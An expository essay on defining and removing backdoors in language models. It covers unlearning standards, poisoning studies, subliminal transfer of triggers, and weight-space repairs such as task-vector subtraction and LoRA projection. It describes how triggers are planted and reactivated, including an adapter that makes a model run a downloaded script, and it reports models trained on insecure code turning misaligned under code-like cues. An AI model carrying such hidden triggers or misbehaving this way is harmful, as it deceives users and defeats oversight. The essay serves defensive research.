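The simplest case is a program that learns a cutoff by returning the smallest positive example. It returns 3 whether trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. Deleting the 3 and retraining gives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the unlearner receives the same model and the same request in both, so its output must have the same distribution.

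Suppose noise puts a retrained cutoff on the wrong side of 6.5 at most 1% of the time. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the first dataset limits the unlearned cutoff to being above 6.5 at most 2.6% of the time, and the second limits it to being below 6.5 at most 2.6% of the time. The cutoff has to be on one side or the other, so no unlearner can meet the standard. For a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, Radić and colleagues show that no finite ε works for all datasets if the unlearner must also leave models nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete.

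The obstacle disappears if the model stores enough information about its training data. In the cutoff case, with 1,000 examples from a million possible values, the ordinary model stores roughly 10 bits about the dataset, while supporting any deletion of up to 100 examples takes on the order of 1,000 bits. A language model stores far more than one boundary point, and nobody has shown that Gaperon-8B's weights are compatible with two datasets for which retraining without the poisoned samples would give different models. But the result means that the weights and the poisoned samples together don't necessarily determine what retraining would have produced.

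### Retrain equivalence and training order

Most work on language models uses a looser standard called retrain equivalence, which a model meets if it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the data to be removed. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, require the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on test inputs to stay below some tolerance. They argue that a large class of methods cannot reliably meet this standard, because the result depends on the order of training as well as the data.

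Language models are trained in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then safety. Yu and colleagues study local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the data to forget. The basic local method, gradient ascent, moves the weights to raise the loss on that data.

The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than it needs. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and another trains on B and then A. Each stage fits its own data while staying near the previous stage's weights, and the two models almost surely end with different weights. Both then unlearn the same data by gradient ascent. The part of the difference between their weights that the forgotten inputs can affect grows at every step, so the gap between their test predictions eventually grows exponentially. After enough steps, the models are too far apart to both be close to the same retrained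 model, so at least one fails the standard.

Gradient ascent can amplify a small difference between two models, as an example with one weight shows. The model's loss on a point with x = 1 and label y is (w − y)², so a gradient ascent step with learning rate 0.1 changes w to w + 0.2(w − y). If two models start with weights 0.72 and 0.74 and train on the same points, y cancels when we subtract one model's updated weight from the other's, and the gap grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. After 20 steps it has grown from 0.02 to about 0.77.

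This exponential growth depends on the squared loss having no maximum, which lets gradient ascent continue indefinitely. Gradient ascent would drive apart any two models whose weights differ slightly, even if they differ only because of the random seed. In practice, people stop early because long gradient ascent ruins a language model, so the experiments are better evidence about real systems than this growth result.

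Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between about 1 billion and 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They kept the first three stages in that order and put the refusal stage first, second, third or last, which gave 20 models. They then used three local methods to unlearn the refusal data from each model: gradient ascent and two variants, NPO and SimNPO, that push less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely.

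The effects of unlearning depended on the order of the earlier training stages. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. When the 14-billion-weight Qwen model was unlearned with gradient ascent, its accuracy fell by 22.5 points if the refusal stage had come third and rose by 5.9 if it had come first. Part of this difference comes from how fast the models forgot, since the model that lost the most accuracy had also forgotten the most in the same number of steps. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage had come last. Some models that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning still diverged once it began.

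In a smaller experiment closer to the backdoor problem, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, in all six possible orders. They then trained the model to unlearn one of the unsafe wordings. Both wordings became unlikely in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. Whether a repair affects more than the exact text it trains on can therefore depend on training history that the person making the repair may not know.

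Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues did not repeat the runs on the largest models with different seeds, so chance could account for some of the 20-point spread. They repeated the experiment with four seeds on a small Qwen model, and the orders still separated clearly in the first few steps. They never trained the reference models without the refusal data, so the experiments show that the unlearned models diverge from one another but not how far each is from a retrained model.

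The result does not cover methods that use the data to be kept, methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or certified procedures with stronger assumptions or access. It also does not cover the simplest backdoor repair, fine-tuning on corrected passages, which needs new text and not just gradients on the poisoned samples. Yu and colleagues conclude that for models trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: independence from training history, retrain equivalence, and reliance on the forgotten data alone.

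### "The model without the poison"

For the Latin-phrase model, "the model without the poison" refers to a family of distributions over trained models. Training on the clean stages in a fixed order gives a distribution, because the weights depend on the random seed. Each order has its own distribution, since the same stages in a different order would almost surely lead to different weights.

A retraining program that keeps the original order could still leave gaps where the poisoned samples were, fill them with other text, or move all later passages forward, which changes nearly every batch after the first deletion. All three are reasonable readings of "train without the poison", and they give different models.

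A claim of (ε, δ)-unlearning has to specify the training procedure it compares against, including the order of the data. A different choice of procedure could change whether the claim holds. The developer can specify the procedure, but somebody who only downloaded the weights usually can't.

A claim about the backdoor alone can still be made if all the clean retrained models respond similarly to the trigger. Suppose they continue in French after the Latin phrase between 0.1% and 0.4% of the time, depending on seed and data order. A repaired model at 0.3% is then inside the range and one at 5% is outside it, and nobody has to choose one clean model as the reference. The clean models may differ a lot in their weights, and even in their mathematics scores, but none of them was trained on text that links the phrase to French.

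## Why a backdoor differs from the influence of training data

The forging argument is about whether certain data influenced a model. Someone repairing a backdoored model usually wants to stop it from doing something when a trigger appears, and the argument does not carry over to that aim.

### The forging argument applied to backdoors

Applied to backdoors, the definition of unlearning that Thudi and colleagues attack would count a model as free of its backdoor if training without the poisoned samples could have produced its weights. If a forger found a clean text that would have led training to exactly the weights of Gaperon-8B, the backdoor would count as removed even though no weight had changed. But anyone who typed the Latin phrase after an English sentence would still get French.

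A few prompts show that the definition gives the wrong answer about the backdoor, whereas in the privacy case a customer can only collect statistical evidence. The wrong answer is a good reason to drop the definition, but not to think that "this model has a backdoor" is ill-defined.

A definition based on behavior avoids the problem. The earlier definition, with k for the Latin phrase, can be turned into one number that depends only on the weights w:

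B(w) = average over test passages x of (Pr[French | x + k] − Pr[French | x])

We can say that the model has the backdoor if B(w) is above some threshold, perhaps 0.05. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 0.98 and 0.001, B is 0.979. If two training runs, one with the Latin samples and one without, end at the same weights, B is the same for both, so either both models have the backdoor or neither does. The forging argument applies only to properties that can differ between models with identical weights, so it does not apply to B.

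Different training data may well be able to produce the same weights, but that doesn't undermine a definition of a backdoor in terms of the weights. If clean text did produce Gaperon-8B's weights, the sensible conclusion would be that clean text had produced a backdoored model.

The comparison assumes that everything except the weights stays the same, including the tokenizer, the sampling method, and any operator instructions before the user's text. Rounding on different processors can shift the probabilities slightly, but this should matter only for a model very close to the threshold.

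The word "removed" does refer to a model's history, but only in implying that the backdoor used to be there. If one owner repairs a model and another happens to train a clean one with identical weights, only the first has removed a backdoor. B(w) shows whether the backdoor is absent now, and anyone with the earlier weights can compute B for those to check that it was present before, without a training log for either calculation.

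### Poisoned data without a backdoor

Researchers have found that poisoned data doesn't always produce a backdoor and that backdoors can have other causes. The definitions therefore disagree in some cases, so it matters which one people use.

The Gaperon models are an ordinary case of backdoored models. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' language-switching triggers work up to 99% of the time.

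The Apertus models, an open multilingual family with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, seem to be an exception. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' report, describes a planted backdoor much like Gaperon's, in which the assistant replies in German when a user asks a question in English and adds a fixed string. The developers included 50 such conversations, each twice, in a corpus of more than 13 trillion tokens. They kept the number very low to limit unintended consequences and to explore a scale of poisoning that nobody had studied. In early tests on the released models, Antoun and colleagues did not reliably get German replies, and they think the small number of examples is a plausible explanation.

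This is weak evidence, since it comes from a footnote about preliminary tests, and "not reliably" does not mean "never". But a much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 or more, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

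The models trained on 100 poisoned documents almost certainly have different weights than they would have had without them. The owner of such a model would have to retrain it under a definition based on training history, but would have nothing to repair under one based on behavior, at least for that trigger.

A backdoor can also fade even though the poisoned samples remain part of the model's training history. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and slowly fell. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned samples had been spread over the earlier batches, but with only three such cases, they draw no conclusion about the pattern.

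### Backdoors without poisoned data

A model can also acquire a backdoor when nobody has altered its training data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed this for an attacker who controls only which clean examples go into which batches. The experiment used an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and a flag-like pattern as the trigger. After ordinary training, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to about 10% of pictures with the trigger, as expected by chance. This rate averaged 91% when the attacker chose the batches but left the pictures and their labels unaltered, compared with above 99% when the training pictures contained the trigger.

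The attack's success varied. The 91% had a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes, and a different trigger, made of nine white lines, averaged at most 34%. Attackers who could not see the model reached 68% at best.

The attack works for the same reason that forging does: a batch of clean examples can produce nearly the same update as a batch of doctored ones. Thudi and colleagues cite this attack as part of the motivation for their argument. Someone trying to repair the model cannot do so by deleting doctored samples, because the training set contains none.

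Language models can pick up backdoors from text that has nothing to do with the trigger. This is a form of subliminal learning, in which a "student" model trains on the output of a "teacher" model and acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the output never mentions that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. For example, a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too.

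*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether a backdoor can spread this way. The teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students shared the teachers' base model and trained only on number sequences a teacher had generated, which contained no names or French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students, and on 0.0% of other prompts. For female names absent from the teachers' training, they did so on 20.2% of prompts. The transfer was partial, since the teachers' own rate was about 95%.

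Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A student trained only on the numbers first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0% at one checkpoint and fell to 8.5% by the last.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, saw a similar difference with a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests. For the trigger that transferred best, students trained on the teacher's text refused at most 3% of triggered prompts, while students trained on its probabilities over ordinary instructions refused between 19.0% and 85.5%, without having seen any backdoor examples. The low rates for text alone may partly reflect how little text the students saw, since the number-sequence student needed many examples.

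Subliminal learning is sensitive to its setup. Dubiński and colleagues found that the backdoor's transfer depended strongly on which weights the LoRA adapter covered, and the title of the 2026 paper on cats and numbers calls the whole effect a LoRA artifact. But a few working cases are enough to show that a student can have the backdoor even when its own training data contains neither the trigger nor the behavior.

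Poisoned data did cause these backdoors indirectly, since the teachers learned theirs from doctored examples, and a broad enough history-based definition could trace them back to the teachers. But it would then have to cover every model whose output ended up in the training text, and nobody has a list of those models for a model that learned from the recent web. To include the image classifier, it would also have to cover the choice of batches.

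The table gives at least one case for each combination.

| | Backdoor present | Backdoor absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned data present** | Gaperon, where Antoun and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% | Apertus, where Antoun and colleagues got no reliable trigger in early tests; the models that Souly and colleagues trained with 100 poisoned documents |
| **Poisoned data absent** | The classifier that Shumailov and colleagues trained on chosen clean batches (91%); the students that Dubiński and colleagues trained on number sequences (23.5%) | The classifier that Shumailov and colleagues trained on random clean batches (about 10%, the chance level) |

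No cell is empty, so "no poisoned data" neither implies "no backdoor" nor follows from it.

### Unlearning methods that leave the effects of poisoning

The definitions also diverge when people try to repair a model by unlearning the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues made this as easy as they reasonably could by giving eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation of the original training. One model was a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2 that judged whether film reviews were positive. They had poisoned 1.5% of its fine-tuning data so that a particular word in a review would trigger the attacker's chosen verdict. None of the methods matched retraining without the poison, and success on one task did not carry over to another. For example, gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in an image classifier but not in GPT-2.

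They offer two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned samples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary samples, so undoing the change takes more steps. The change also lies almost at right angles to the updates that clean data produce, so further training on clean data does little to reverse it. This second explanation fits the Latin phrase, because ordinary English passages never contain it, and training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. It may also be why the attack faded only slowly in Souly and colleagues' clean-training runs.

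Fine-tuning on corrected passages that contain the trigger doesn't have this problem. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* repairs models this way, and also trains a comparison model on texts without triggers to measure how much of the backdoor would have faded anyway.

An experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues separates the influence of training data from the model's behavior. They added faint random noise to some of the training samples and recorded it. The noise barely affected the model's predictions, but the trained model's gradients were correlated with the recorded noise. After unlearning, most methods appeared to have worked according to a standard membership inference test, but the noise test showed that the influence remained. Someone with the record of the noise could therefore read part of the model's history from its weights, but no one else could.

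Later results are also mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, finds that how well these methods remove poisoning varies a lot with the type of attack and its settings. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that gradient ascent on the poisoned samples often leaves the trigger active but with a different target, a failure that the usual measurements miss. For example, the Latin phrase might start producing German instead of French. The attack success rate for French would be zero and the model would handle ordinary English well, yet the phrase would still control its output.

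B(w) would miss this too, because it measures only French. A broader measure could compare all the model's output probabilities with and without the phrase, but it would need to allow for normal reactions, since a sensible model may well comment on three words of Latin in an English text. Forging is not a problem for either measure, because the weights determine its value, but somebody has to decide which behavior to measure.

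### What retraining covers that a behavioral definition misses

Retraining without the poisoned samples doesn't require that decision, because it removes everything that came from those samples alone, including behavior nobody thought to test for.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such behavior can escape notice. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code alone can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to a standard set of questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for the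 one trained on 90%.

Nobody had planted that cue, and the instruction apparently worked because it resembled the coding tasks in the training data. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, much as a developer might try to repair them. The models could then behave well on the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained code-like cues.

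To catch this with a formula like B(w), a tester would have to substitute Python formatting for k, and it is hard to see why anyone would think to do that beforehand. Retraining without the insecure code requires no such guess, which is an advantage of the history-based view. A longer list of tests reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it.

Retraining also has limits, because it removes only the poison that somebody has identified. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if unidentified poison stays in the data, the new model learns the trigger again. Even a little might be enough. If Gaperon's developers had to find the 25,600 Latin-phrase samples and missed 1% of them, 256 would remain, slightly more than the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' results. A language switch is a different behavior and might need more, but deleting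 most of the poison is not a safe plan.

An attacker can use deletion as part of the attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who adds points to the training data that together have almost no effect on the model's predictions, then asks the owner to delete some of them. The deleted points were hiding the effect of the others, so even if the owner removes their influence completely, the model ends up worse than before.

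Two models with identical weights behave the same way, whatever their training history. They even respond the same way to the same further training, so if one came from clean data and the other from sabotage, they are equally safe. But nobody can work out everything a model would do from its weights, as the search over nine-token strings showed, so its training history is valuable evidence. If a developer can show that a model never saw text linking a rare phrase to French, a hidden trigger of that kind becomes much less likely, without anyone having to search for it.

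Backdoors made without poisoned data weaken this evidence, so a useful record would have to cover more than the dataset. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness that selects their batches came from. The verifiable random function in Wang and colleagues' unlearning scheme would be one way to do that. For subliminal learning, the record would also have to identify the models that wrote the training text and where those models came from.

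History also matters for deciding who is responsible. Suppose two companies release identical weights, and both models switch to French after the Latin phrase. At one company a contractor planted the samples on purpose, and at the other the link came from a badly filtered collection of legal texts. Users face the same risk from both models, but a court, an insurer or a company's own security team would treat the two cases differently, and would need training records to tell them apart.

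Data protection raises the same kind of question. *Hard to Forget* (2021), a paper on attacks that slow unlearning, notes that organizations holding user data worry about civil litigation. It also cites an argument by Veale, Binns and Edwards that the law could treat models as personal data. Someone who withdraws consent objects to the use of their record, even if the model never shows signs of it. The forging argument applies in full to that complaint, because the model's good behavior doesn't resolve it.

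## Distances, directions and regions in weight space

Two models with identical weights either both have a backdoor or both lack it, but the same may not hold for models with similar weights. A model with 8 billion weights can be represented as a point in a space with 8 billion dimensions. If models without backdoors occupied a recognizable region of that space, removing a backdoor could be defined as moving the model into that region.

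### The same function at distant points

The usual distance between two models is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. Consider a network with one hidden unit that computes

a · ReLU(bx)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. With (a, b) = (4, 1), the output is 4x for every positive x and zero for the rest. With (a, b) = (1, 4) the output is exactly the same, although the two points lie √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, apart. Dividing a by a positive number and multiplying b by it never changes the function, so equivalent models can be as far apart as one likes. The point (0.004, 1,000) is about 999 away from (4, 1).

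Larger networks have another symmetry. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the output. A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings. Many language models use smoother units, for which rescaling fails but reordering still works. LoRA also has its own rescaling, since doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged.

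A very short move, however, can switch a backdoor off. Suppose the unit that fine-tuning silences in the earlier example outputs 100 · ReLU(s + b), with s = 1 after the Latin phrase. Lowering b from −0.9 to −1.1 reduces the output after the phrase from 10 to 0 and moves the model only 0.2 in weight space.

Measuring the shortest distance over all equivalent arrangements would account for the symmetries, but not for the move of 0.2. It would also require choosing one clean model to measure from, out of the many that clean training could produce.

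### Subtracting a trigger vector

A direction in weight space might be more informative than a distance. A task vector, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the weights it started from. Adding the vector to the original model gives it the ability learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting it can remove an ability.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, asked whether a backdoor behaves like one of these vectors. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions. They fine-tuned its image half on three sets of photos and put a trigger (a patch, a noise overlay or a slight warping) into 3% of the training pictures. To estimate the trigger's vector, they trained the backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered pictures with the attacker's labels,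 which deliberately strengthens the backdoor. They then moved the weights the opposite way:

trigger vector = weights after the extra poisoning − backdoored weights

repaired weights = backdoored weights − α × trigger vector

They chose α by trying several values. Across the nine combinations of dataset and trigger, the attack success rate was between 91% and 100% before the subtraction and at most 2% after it. The repaired models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.6%.

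Abdelraheem and colleagues explain this by saying that the backdoor is "disentangled" from the model's other abilities. If θ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, and C and T for the clean and trigger vectors, disentanglement means that

- on a clean picture, a model with weights θ + C + T gives the same output as one with weights θ + C
- on a triggered picture, it gives the same output as one with weights θ + T

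Disentanglement concerns the model's outputs on two sets of inputs. Both vectors may change every weight in the network, so disentanglement does not locate the backdoor in a limited part of the weights.

Taken literally, the definition has the odd consequence that removing the trigger vector should make the model answer a triggered picture as it would have before any fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, that earlier model classified about 62% of clean pictures correctly, against 89% after fine-tuning. An attack success rate near zero is consistent with either accuracy, because it counts only the pictures that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

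To test the hypothesis, Abdelraheem and colleagues subtracted the scaled trigger vector from the whole weight change caused by fine-tuning and called the remainder the clean vector. Any vector can be subtracted this way, so the split alone is not evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence is that the combined model and the separate ones rarely disagreed on the relevant pictures over a wide range of scales. A trigger vector from a model trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, also removed the same kind of backdoor from models trained on other photos, even when the attacker's target label was different.

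These are image models with a fixed set of labels, so the results are only suggestive for a language model that writes text. The estimate also requires triggered examples or a good reconstruction of the trigger. A clean model's weights also have some component along the trigger vector, so measuring how much the attack added requires the clean weights.

### When the whole attack is in an adapter

The zero point is available in the easy case described earlier, where deleting a poisoned LoRA adapter restores a clean base model exactly. Anyone with the published base model can confirm the removal by comparing its weight file with the restored model's.

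In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) checked this case by setting B to zero in poisoned adapters for several open language models. The attack success rate fell to 0% every time. When they retrained one of these models on the backdoor, it learned at almost exactly the same pace as the untouched base model.

Deleting the adapter also removes the behavior it was meant to add. One of Fu and Gao's adapters taught a model to begin its answers with a particular heading, and setting B to zero reduced compliance from 100% to 0%. The guarantee also depends on the base model being clean, which comparing files cannot show.

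### Projection, and five examples that undo it

Most owners want to remove the backdoor and keep the rest of the adapter. Fu and Gao studied this most closely on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They trained an adapter on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, which trained the model to respond to a code comment resembling a debugging flag with a command that downloads and runs a script.

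The adapter consists of 168 pairs of matrices B and A, one for each matrix that it modifies. For every pair, Fu and Gao ran 12 instructions with and without each of six suffixes and recorded how the suffix changed the adapter's output. They then found u, the direction (a vector of length 1) along which those 72 changes varied most, and removed from B everything that points along it:

new B = B − u(uᵀB)

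Here uᵀB gives the extent of each column of B along u. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and a column of B is (5, 5), the column extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along u. Subtracting 7u, or (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u. This operation, called a projection, took about five seconds for the whole adapter. The adapter can no longer change the network's activations along u.

The attack success rate fell from 60.4% to 0% on 240 prompts, and from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 prompts built from new instructions. Both starting rates average over the exact trigger, which had worked every time, and 19 other suffixes.

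It is less clear that u is the backdoor's direction. The projection worked just as well when Fu and Gao computed u from polite endings such as ", thank you", and they prove a bound that helps explain why. Multiplying by B stretches any input most along B's strongest direction, so nearly any suffix gives nearly the same u. A defender can therefore compute u without knowing the trigger, but u reflects the adapter more than the attack. When Fu and Gao applied the projection to a harmless adapter that had taught the model to answer briefly, the average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141. Every adapter has a strongest direction, so finding nothing along u is not a sign that someone has removed a backdoor.

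Fu and Gao then tried to restore the backdoor. They merged the repaired adapter into the base model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch (one pass through the examples), the attack worked on all 12 test prompts. The clean base model, given the same training, had an attack success rate of 0% after one epoch and 100% after two. The table gives the rates for this and several other starting points.

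| Starting point | Before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Poisoned adapter after projection | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Poisoned adapter with six of eight directions removed on both sides | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
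| Harmless adapter after random rotation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.309 |

The row for the clean base model is essential because five examples are enough to plant this backdoor in a model that never had it. The backdoor's return after two epochs is therefore not evidence that the repair failed. The evidence is the difference in first-epoch loss, which was 0.399 for the projected model and 2.270 for the clean base model. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.10 for a typical correct token of the attacker's text, so the projected model was already much closer to reproducing that text.

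Other published repairs did little better. Li and Kim's projection method for adapters edits both the input and the output side, but the backdoor's success rate returned to between 92% and 97% after one epoch of retraining. The method from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* left a success rate of 27.5% on the 240 prompts before any retraining. Fu and Gao attribute this to overlap between the trigger's direction and the direction the adapter uses for ordinary text.

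The cause seems to be what the projection leaves behind. After one projection, 58% of the trigger's measured effect on the adapter's output remained, spread over the other directions. Fu and Gao repeated the projection on both sides for up to six rounds, which reduced the remainder to 12%. The success rate after one epoch was 100% in the first two rounds, then fell to 75%, 42%, 8% and 0%. But by the sixth round the projections had removed two thirds of B's size, and after two epochs the success rate was 100% in every round. Removing directions can at best return the model to the clean base, and by then little of the adapter is left.

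### Size, strength and where the change points

Fu and Gao also ran controls in which distance from the clean base did not predict how quickly a model learned the backdoor. This distance is the size of the merged adapter, which was 4.4 for the poisoned adapter and 10.1 for the harmless one. They added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its size matched the harmless one's, and the backdoor still came back to 100% in one epoch. When they instead rotated the poisoned adapter's B matrix at random without changing its size, the model learned the backdoor no faster than the clean base did.

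The last row of the table is a stricter control. The harmless adapter made the backdoor harder to plant, with a success rate of 41.7% after two epochs, because its training had pushed the weights in a direction that opposed the effect of the poisoned examples. Fu and Gao multiplied each B in that adapter by a random rotation, which preserved the adapter's size and all 1,344 of its singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) to within about two millionths. The resistance disappeared, and the success rate after two epochs rose to 100%.

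A criterion based only on sizes and singular values could not tell those two adapters apart. The difference that matters is the direction of the change relative to the rest of the network. The rotation result comes from 12 prompts and one random seed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, although the harmless adapter's figure held up at 42% with 50 prompts and three seeds. The control also tests resistance to a new backdoor rather than removal of an existing one, since the harmless adapter never had a backdoor.

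Projecting out a single direction does not always remove a backdoor. On Spark-X2.6-4B, a larger model, the projection reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 16.2%, and the exact trigger still worked every time. The attack stopped only when Fu and Gao shrank the whole adapter to 30% of its strength, which suggests that the backdoor was spread across all eight of the adapter's directions. In another case, the trigger was a sentence style, double negation, and 54% of attacks still worked after the projection.

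The proposed edit removes six of the eight directions on both sides in one pass. This kept the success rate at 0% after one epoch on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the rate still reached 100% after one epoch on InternLM2.5-1.8B. The best results came from filling the emptied directions with ones from a harmless adapter. The success rate after two epochs was then 43% over 50 prompts and three seeds, about the same as for the harmless adapter alone. But a defender who already has a harmless adapter for the same job could use that instead.

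### Comparing with a clean reference

OrthoPurify is a projection method that uses a clean reference to choose its directions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, designed it for models that answer questions about images. In most of their experiments the attacker fine-tunes only the small network that passes image features to the language model. (They call this an adapter too, but it is not necessarily a LoRA adapter.)

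The defender starts from the published weights and fine-tunes them for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is far too little to finish the training, but the main directions of the weight change settle within the first few steps. The defender then measures the angles between the ten strongest directions of this change and those of the suspect model's change. In an analysis with five directions, most of the suspect model's directions lay within 30° of a clean counterpart and one was more than 70° away. OrthoPurify projects out every direction that is more than 50° away.

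The attack success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Fine-tuning on clean data left it above 83% for five of the six attacks in one pairing of model and task. The result depended heavily on which directions were removed. With a patch trigger, removing three of the ten directions at random left an average rate of 71%, with wide variation between draws, and removing the three that best matched the clean reference left 84%.

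Yang and colleagues tried the reverse experiment, keeping only the unusual directions of the change, and the attack mostly failed. It is hard to say that the backdoor is located in those directions, because they were necessary for it but could not produce it alone. As in Fu and Gao's rotation test, singular values were no help, since they were nearly identical in backdoored and clean models.

The reactivation results for OrthoPurify look better than Fu and Gao's, but they come from a weaker test. Yang and colleagues retrained undefended and repaired models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. The undefended model and two models repaired by pruning (deleting suspicious neurons or channels) recovered high attack success rates with as few as 50 examples, while the rate for OrthoPurify rose substantially more slowly. The comparison did not include a model that never had the backdoor, so the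 slow rise could mean that OrthoPurify left nothing of the backdoor, or only that it left less than pruning did. Fu and Gao borrowed the idea of a briefly trained clean reference for one of their own repairs, but did not include OrthoPurify's projection in their reactivation test.

### Basins and the paths between them

The criterion could be a region of weight space instead of a point or a direction. The region could be a basin, which is an area of low loss surrounded by higher loss. One might hope that clean and backdoored models lie in different basins.

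Researchers compare two models by moving through weight space from one to the other and recording the loss along the way. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) calls two low-loss models connected along a path if the loss at every point is no higher than the linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends. The simplest path is the straight line (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and t goes from 0 to 1.

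Whether a barrier separates the two versions of a · ReLU(bx) depends on the path between them. The midpoint of the straight line from (4, 1) to (1, 4) is (2.5, 2.5), where the output is 6.25x instead of 4x. The squared error there is about 5.1 at x = 1, so the line crosses a barrier even though the models at its ends compute the same function. A curved path through (2, 2) that keeps ab equal to 4 has no error.

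Lubana and colleagues therefore allow for symmetries in their main claim, which is that two models use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them even after their neurons are reordered to match. They define mechanisms by behavior, so two models are mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as a new background behind the object in a photo, leave both models' losses unaffected.

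In one experiment, researchers trained some image classifiers on ordinary photos and others on photos with small added boxes whose positions gave away the correct labels. The classifiers trained with boxes came to rely on them, much as a backdoored model relies on its trigger. The researchers found no straight low-loss path between the two kinds of classifier, with or without reordering their neurons, but they easily found curved ones. Ordinary fine-tuning usually ends at a model that a straight low-loss path joins to the original, so training on clean data may leave the unwanted mechanism in place. A rise in loss along the straight path between two models indicates that they use different mechanisms, but the lack of one does not prove that their mechanisms are the same.

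Clean and backdoored models can also fall in the same low-loss region if the loss is measured only on clean inputs. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used this to repair image classifiers, using a small amount of clean data to find a path between two models. Most models in the middle of the path resisted the backdoor and stayed accurate on clean images. Low loss on clean data alone therefore cannot define a backdoor-free region, so the loss has to include triggered inputs.

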